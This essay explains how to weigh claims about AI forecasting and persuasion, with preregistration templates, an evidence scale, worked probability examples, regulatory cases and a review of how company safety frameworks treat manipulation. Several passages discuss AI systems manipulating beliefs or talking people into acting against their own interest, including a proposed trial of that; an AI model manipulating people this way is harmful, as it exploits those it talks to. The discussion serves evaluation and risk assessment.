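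Both papers report predictions that failed, which is some evidence of good faith. Fukushima's main prediction was wrong. Rhodes and Singer expected 60% to 90% of the rules they extracted from one article of the EU's AI Act to apply directly to an AI system's own behaviour, but the figure was 39.3%. Someone inventing predictions afterwards would probably have made them match the results. This argument doesn't help when every prediction in a private file succeeded, which is when an evaluator most needs independent evidence of when the predictions were written.

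A study should be registered before its data are analysed, not just before the paper is released. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) registered *Frontier Lag*, their study of AI research papers, on the Open Science Framework, and say that they did so before posting the paper online. Whether they registered it before analysing the data matters more. Because a third party holds the record, readers can look up the registration date and ask whether the analysis came later.

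### Two model registrations

Here are registrations for two invented claims. A company says its AI forecasts events better than a prediction market, and a campaign group says its chatbot gets people to vote.

| | Forecasting claim | Persuasion claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The system's forecasts have a lower average Brier score than the market price. | A ten-minute conversation with the chatbot raises turnout more than the group's usual leaflet does. |
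| System | One exact model version, with its prompts and search tools attached | The same, including the chatbot's hidden instructions |
| Cases | 800 yes-or-no questions that open on a named exchange from February to July 2027 and resolve within three months. An outsider draws them at random, with no more than one about any event. | 20,000 registered voters who agree to take part. A computer assigns half to the chatbot and half to the leaflet. |
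| Rival | The market price at noon on the day of the forecast, which the system also sees | The leaflet |
| Runs | Five per question, with the median as the forecast | One conversation per person |
| Main measure | The average difference in Brier score | The difference in turnout, from official records of who voted |
| Exclusions | Only questions that the exchange cancels. A missing forecast counts as 50%. | None. People who close the chat early stay in the chatbot group. |
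| Stopping rule | One analysis, after the last question resolves | One analysis, after officials release the records |
| The claim succeeds if | The 95% interval lies entirely on the system's side of zero. | The 95% interval lies entirely above zero. |
| The claim fails if | The interval rules out an advantage of 0.01. | The interval rules out a gain of two percentage points. |
| Earlier attempts | Every model, prompt and trial run so far, with its result | The same, including earlier trials on voters |
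| Publication | The outsider publishes every forecast and outcome by 30 November 2027. | A university publishes the result within three months of the records, whatever it is. |

The registration should state that any result meeting neither condition is inconclusive. The company then can't treat a tie as a near miss. If the score differences have a standard deviation of 0.10, a tie over 800 questions would give an interval from about −0.007 to 0.007. That rules out an advantage of 0.01, so the claim fails.

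The 800 questions come from the usual formula, which asks for about 780 to give an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.01. If the company thinks its advantage is only 0.002, it has to say so beforehand and find about 20,000 questions. For the chatbot, if about half of the voters turn out, detecting a gain of two points requires

7.84 × 2 × 0.25/0.02² = 9,800

people in each group. The persuasion trial measures turnout because American states keep records of who voted. For a claim about switched votes, the group would need a survey, and the registration would need a rule for people who don't answer it.

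### Objections and partial remedies

AI companies release new models so often that a slow test may finish after the model it tests is no longer available. Gringras and Salahshoor found that the median research paper tested a model well behind the best one available at the time of testing. The gap was about 1.3 times that between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full gave the date of the tests, so readers often can't work out how old a result is.

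A rolling test deals with most of this problem. It keeps adding questions under the same rules and starts a new record for each version, as in CSEP or FutureEval's seasonal bot tournaments. An evaluator could also register a test of the service instead of one model, using whatever the company sells on the day of each question. The result would describe the company's record but couldn't show which version produced it. For influence claims, a campaign could keep the same random control group for years and compare it with the rest of its list after every election.

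Plans can also be vague. "We will compare the chatbot with a control group" leaves open almost every choice that Simmons and colleagues simulated. A simple check is to give the plan to two analysts and see whether they would run the same analysis. Researchers can ignore a precise plan too, but readers can detect this by comparing the plan with the paper line by line. Velez and colleagues made this easy in their trial of hidden persuasion by listing their six departures from the plan.

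Cheating is harder to prevent. Vaccaro acknowledges that someone could try hundreds of versions in private and register only the one that worked. In her template, she asks researchers to disclose their trial runs and confirm that they haven't started collecting data, but a dishonest researcher could lie about both. A rolling test of forecasts is much harder to cheat in this way, because nobody can test 100 prompts against events that haven't happened yet.

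Vaccaro quotes the economists Horton and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that the benefit of preregistration is hard to see "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". She replies that cheap experiments make it easier to search for a result, so registration matters more. Both have a point. If a claim is only about how a chatbot answers questions, a sceptic can quickly rerun the test with new prompts, which may be more informative than any registration. But nobody can check a claim about an election this way, because the election can't be rerun.

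A preregistered test can still measure the wrong thing, as Fukushima's failed prediction shows. His theory described where the groups of agents would end up, but he registered a test of where they would be after eight rounds. He later calculated that, at roughly the predicted turning point, 67% of the groups that started mostly wrong would still have been wrong after eight rounds even if his theory and its inputs were correct. His registered criterion required fewer than 20%, so even a correct theory would have failed the test. The theory's inputs also turned out to be wrong.

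He could have found the flaw by running that calculation before he registered. An evaluator can do the same by inventing data in which the claim is true, applying the planned analysis, and checking that it usually gives the right answer. A rolling test lets the organisers correct a bad measure for the next round, but neither that correction nor labelling the results exploratory fixes the round they have already run.

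Researchers also need to explore, because they can't register a discovery they don't expect. Preregistration allows this as long as they label the exploratory analysis and test what it suggests on new data. After his prediction failed, Fukushima considered three explanations. The first was that the agents tended to agree with whatever a claim asserted, true or false. He wrote down what he would expect to see under each explanation, again in a local file, and then reworded four false claims to deny what they had originally asserted. Between 0% and 43% of the agents ended up on the correct side with the original wording, and 98% to 100% did with the new wording, the result he expected only under the first explanation.

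## Decide how much weight the claim gets

A preregistered test can take months, and most after-the-fact claims will never get one. An evaluator still has to decide what to do about them.

### A graded scale

The scale below is a proposal, not an established standard. It ranks evidence by how many alternative explanations the evidence rules out, such as luck, unreported attempts, leaked answers, or people who would have acted the same way anyway.

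| Evidence | Prediction claim | Influence claim | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A story with no date, or one that could not have turned out false | A founder remembers that his AI foresaw a crash. | A consultant says her chatbot won an election. | Ignore |
| A dated, specific claim with no count of attempts or no comparison | Someone published the forecast the night before the vote. | In a chat log, a voter writes that the chatbot persuaded him. | Investigate |
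| A full record that beats good rivals, but that nobody planned as a test | The system beat the market price on every question it answered last year. | Voters who missed the message because of a server failure voted differently. | Test |
| One preregistered test, with a promise to publish | The system beats the market on new questions. | A randomised trial finds an effect on turnout. | Rely on it for small, reversible decisions |
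| The same result from independent testers | It beats the market again on later questions. | A second trial, on other voters, finds a similar effect. | Rely on it for similar uses |

Ignoring a story means leaving one's opinion unchanged, not concluding that the story is false. If an evaluator gave a claim a 5% chance of being true before hearing an undated anecdote, 5% is still the right figure afterwards.

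Different parts of one claim can deserve different weight. MogIA's prediction of the 2016 election was worth investigating because it has a reliable date, but its supposed success in 2004 deserves no weight. A careful backtest can justify a live test, but no more than that, because the model's training data may have included the answers.

The top grade resembles a standard that regulators already use. In its code of practice for general-purpose AI, the European Commission (2025) asks for model evaluations with internal validity (the result is accurate in the test setting), external validity (the result is a fair guide to what happens elsewhere) and reproducibility (others can get consistent results from the same data and methods). For claims about human behaviour, reproducibility in this sense isn't enough. Anyone can recalculate a forecaster's Brier score for 2026 and get the same number,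 but this doesn't show that she will do as well in 2027. The scale therefore requires new events or new people.

### Nine by-elections out of ten

In an invented example, a vendor reports that its AI correctly called nine of the last ten by-elections. The vendor posted each call on a public website the day before the vote, so the dates are sound and the claim deserves investigation. An obvious rival is someone who always picks the betting favourite and is right 80% of the time. The chance that this person gets at least nine out of ten is

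10 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2 + 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.38

For a forecaster who is right 90% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.74. The likelihood ratio is 0.74/0.38, or about 2. An evaluator who initially saw a 20% chance that the AI was that accurate, and an 80% chance that it was no better than picking favourites, should raise the 20% to 33%.

The evaluator then asks how many versions the vendor ran and learns that this was the best record of five. The chance that at least one of five gets nine or more is 0.91 for the 80% forecaster and over 0.99 for the 90% forecaster. The ratio falls to 1.1, so the evaluator's 20% rises only to 22%.

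Even this calculation favours the vendor, because it treats a score of nine as if it might have been ten. Five independent versions that were each right 90% of the time would have an 88% chance of producing at least one score of ten, so a best score of exactly nine is evidence against the vendor.

| | Ratio for "at least nine" | 20% becomes | Ratio for "exactly nine" | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
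| The only record | 2.0 | 33% | 1.4 | 27% |
| The best of five | 1.1 | 22% | 0.25 | 6% |

The 6% is too low if the five versions shared most of their mistakes, as versions of one product probably would. If they made identical predictions, the five records would count as only one, and the correct figure would be 27%. The evaluator's estimate should therefore fall between 6% and 27%, which still makes the vendor's claim improbable.

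Comparing the picks race by race could be more informative. Suppose the favourites won eight of these ten by-elections, and the AI picked the favourite in nine of them. A bettor who always picked the favourite would then have got eight of the vendor's nine successes, missing only the race in which the AI picked an outsider who won.

A proper test would take far more than ten races. By the usual formula for 80% power, the evaluator needs about 70 by-elections if the AI picks someone other than the favourite in a tenth of races and is right every time. If it does so in a fifth of races and is right three times out of four, the evaluator needs about 150. Parliamentary by-elections are too rare for this, but British councils hold by-elections in most weeks, and the vendor could forecast those.

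### When a weak report is worth a test

How likely a claim is to be true and what to do about it are separate questions. A smoke alarm that is usually wrong is still worth getting out of bed for, because checking takes a minute and a fire could kill the household. In its simplest form, the rule is to run a test if

p × B > C

where p is the probability that the ability is real, B is the harm that finding it would prevent, and C is the cost of the test.

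The simple rule leaves out two things, since tests make mistakes and precautions cost money. Suppose a bank hears a second-hand story that a new chatbot can talk customers into transferring their savings to strangers. The bank thinks there is a 2% chance that this is true. If it is true and the bank does nothing, it will lose $50 million. Precautions would prevent the loss but cost $5 million. A test costs $200,000, detects a real ability 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. (All of these figures are invented.)

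| What the bank does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,000,000 |
| Takes precautions at once | $5,000,000 |
| Tests first, and takes precautions only if the test is positive | $725,000 |

Testing is the cheapest choice, even though the story has only a 2% chance of being true. With these figures, it stays the cheapest as long as that chance is between about 1.2% and 33%. Below that range the bank should ignore the story, and above it the bank should take precautions without waiting for a test.

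OpenAI faced a decision of this kind on 7 August 2026, when it concluded that Astra, a model it hadn't yet released, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company then began monitoring all of Astra's work with software tools and required its strictest security for the model. The monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and a significant number of Astra jobs were still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI did not announce that it believed the model met the threshold until 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. The August precautions could still have been a sensible decision if later evidence had suggested that Astra was below the threshold.

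The same weak evidence can't support a sales claim. A bank that tests for an ability it thinks has a 2% chance of existing is itself harmed if it is wrong, whereas a company that advertises the ability exposes its customers to that harm. At those odds, the advertisement has a 98% chance of being false. Similarly, the by-election vendor could truthfully advertise that one of its five versions predicted nine races out of ten correctly, but it has no good basis for saying that its AI beats the betting favourite.

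US regulators have acted against sellers on roughly these grounds. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission announced settlements with two investment firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a total of $400,000. Delphia had told the public that its AI used clients' data to predict which companies were about to do well, and the commission found that the firm had no such capability. Global Predictions had misrepresented its "expert AI-driven forecasts". Both cases were about whether the firms had the technology they described, so the settlements don't establish how accurate an advertised forecaster must be.

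The Federal Trade Commission has long expected companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they advertise it. In 2025 it applied this standard to Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the commission, independent testing found the tool was 53% accurate on general text. The settlement barred Workado from advertising the tool's effectiveness without reliable evidence. A company that advertises an accuracy figure for its forecasts makes the same kind of claim.

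### How safety frameworks treat manipulation

When AI companies decide which dangerous abilities to look for before they release a model, they treat manipulation more tentatively than cyberattacks or biological weapons.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was still applying to Astra in September 2026, tracks three areas of capability, and persuasion isn't one of them. When OpenAI introduced this version, it said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, including its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Some critics objected to the removal. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators rather than a core risk.

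OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, lists manipulation as one of four "systemic" risks. The category includes influence operations and election interference. OpenAI describes tiers of increasing danger for the other three risks but not for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

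OpenAI's argument has merit for influence operations, because their harm depends on who runs them and how many people they reach, which laboratory tests can't measure. Its own monitoring caught the Russian and Iranian operations of 2026. But monitoring shows only what users did with a model, not what their targets would have believed otherwise. Randomised trials can measure that for one-to-one conversations, and a company can run them before releasing a model. So although OpenAI's argument supports monitoring, it is a poor reason to skip these trials.

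Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to add to severe harm. The company measures the added harm against a world without generative AI, so the threshold is explicitly counterfactual. It also sets alert thresholds to warn it before a model reaches this one. Version 3.1, from April 2026, was the latest version Google DeepMind listed in late July.

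The company calls this threshold exploratory too, and existing experiments can't easily show whether a model has reached it. Google DeepMind (2026) presented its manipulation trial as part of the same effort, but nobody in that trial faced a decision with severe consequences. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes harmful manipulation among the abilities the company assesses, so of these three companies, only OpenAI prefers to look for it mainly after release.

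The EU code is firmer in requiring companies to look for harmful manipulation, which is one of four risks that providers must always assess, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A comment by the European Partnership for Democracy (2025) quotes a definition of this risk as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers". Companies may show that they comply with the EU's AI Act in ways other than following the code. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), enforcement of the underlying rules was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

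The code is less settled on how to test for manipulation. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting where a taskforce of signatory companies was still discussing what a realistic scenario would look like. So if two companies both report testing for manipulation, an evaluator can't assume they tested for the same thing.

Under the code, a company that suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to a death, even indirectly, must send the authorities an initial report within ten days of learning that the model was involved. The root cause analysis can wait for the final report, which is due within 60 days of the company resolving the incident. An initial report is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that a chatbot caused the death.

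### The cost of dismissing a true claim

An evaluator who has seen many weak claims may mistakenly start to reject every claim. Suppose a sceptic will believe the by-election vendor only if its record is better than picking favourites at the 5% significance level. No record over ten races could meet that standard, because if favourites win 80% of the time, someone who always picks them has a 10.7% chance of getting all ten right. Even a perfect forecaster would need 14 races. When a small test doesn't detect an ability, the evaluator should check whether it could have done so.

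A sceptical judgement about AI needs a date, just as a forecast does. In 2025 Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He still thinks that was probably true at the time, but by August 2026 he had concluded that AI forecasters were close to human performance.

Sceptics can also state in advance what would prove them wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan did much of this in their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, when they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting or persuasion. In the passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, they argue that AI can "blow past" people only at tasks where human limitations matter a great deal, such as chess. They think that most of the remaining error in forecasting and persuasion comes from chance, and that people are already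 near the limit.

The forecasting half is specific enough to test. AI would have to beat trained forecasters, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at predicting geopolitical events such as elections. The claim doesn't define "meaningfully", so an evaluator has to choose a number. They might reasonably choose a lead of five points on FutureEval's scale, which means giving 84% to events that happen when the professionals give 80%. If scores vary as much as they did in spring 2026, detecting a lead that large takes about 100 shared questions, or one season. It would take longer with geopolitical questions alone, since FutureEval also includes questions on other topics, such as car deliveries.

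By that standard the forecasting half still held in December 2026, because the best bots had roughly matched the professionals but not overtaken them, though it may not hold for long. In July 2026 Astral Codex Ten put the best bots at about 31 on another Metaculus scale and the top professionals at 36, with bots gaining 0.9 points a month. At that rate, bots would catch up around the end of 2026 and lead by about 17 points in mid-2028.

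De Neufville gives a reason to doubt that people are near the limit. He thinks human forecasters often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, whereas an AI can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one Metaculus Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Any human error that comes from lack of time is reducible. Researchers could test this argument by giving professionals more time and seeing whether their scores improve.

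The allowance for "simple automated tools" could make the prediction hard to refute. If a chatbot counts as a simple tool, a team that copied the best bot's forecasts could never fall behind it. A fair test would have to name the permitted tools beforehand. The phrase seems to fit a search engine or a spreadsheet better than a chatbot.

The persuasion half of the prediction has fared worse, though AI's win over professional canvassers only partly tested whether it can get people to act against their own interest. A more direct test would offer participants a choice between £5 and £3 for themselves and randomly assign them to an AI, a trained negotiator or a neutral chat. The AI and the negotiators would try to get people to take the £3 without offering anything in return. If the AI clearly beat the negotiators, and did so again in a second trial, that would refute that half of the prediction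 for small sums. Larger stakes would be more informative, but talking people out of money they need would be hard to justify.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, describes the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. Both may soon be falsified, but it is premature to say that either already has been. As of December 2026, the evidence on persuasion is strong enough to justify the more direct test, but too indirect to replace it.
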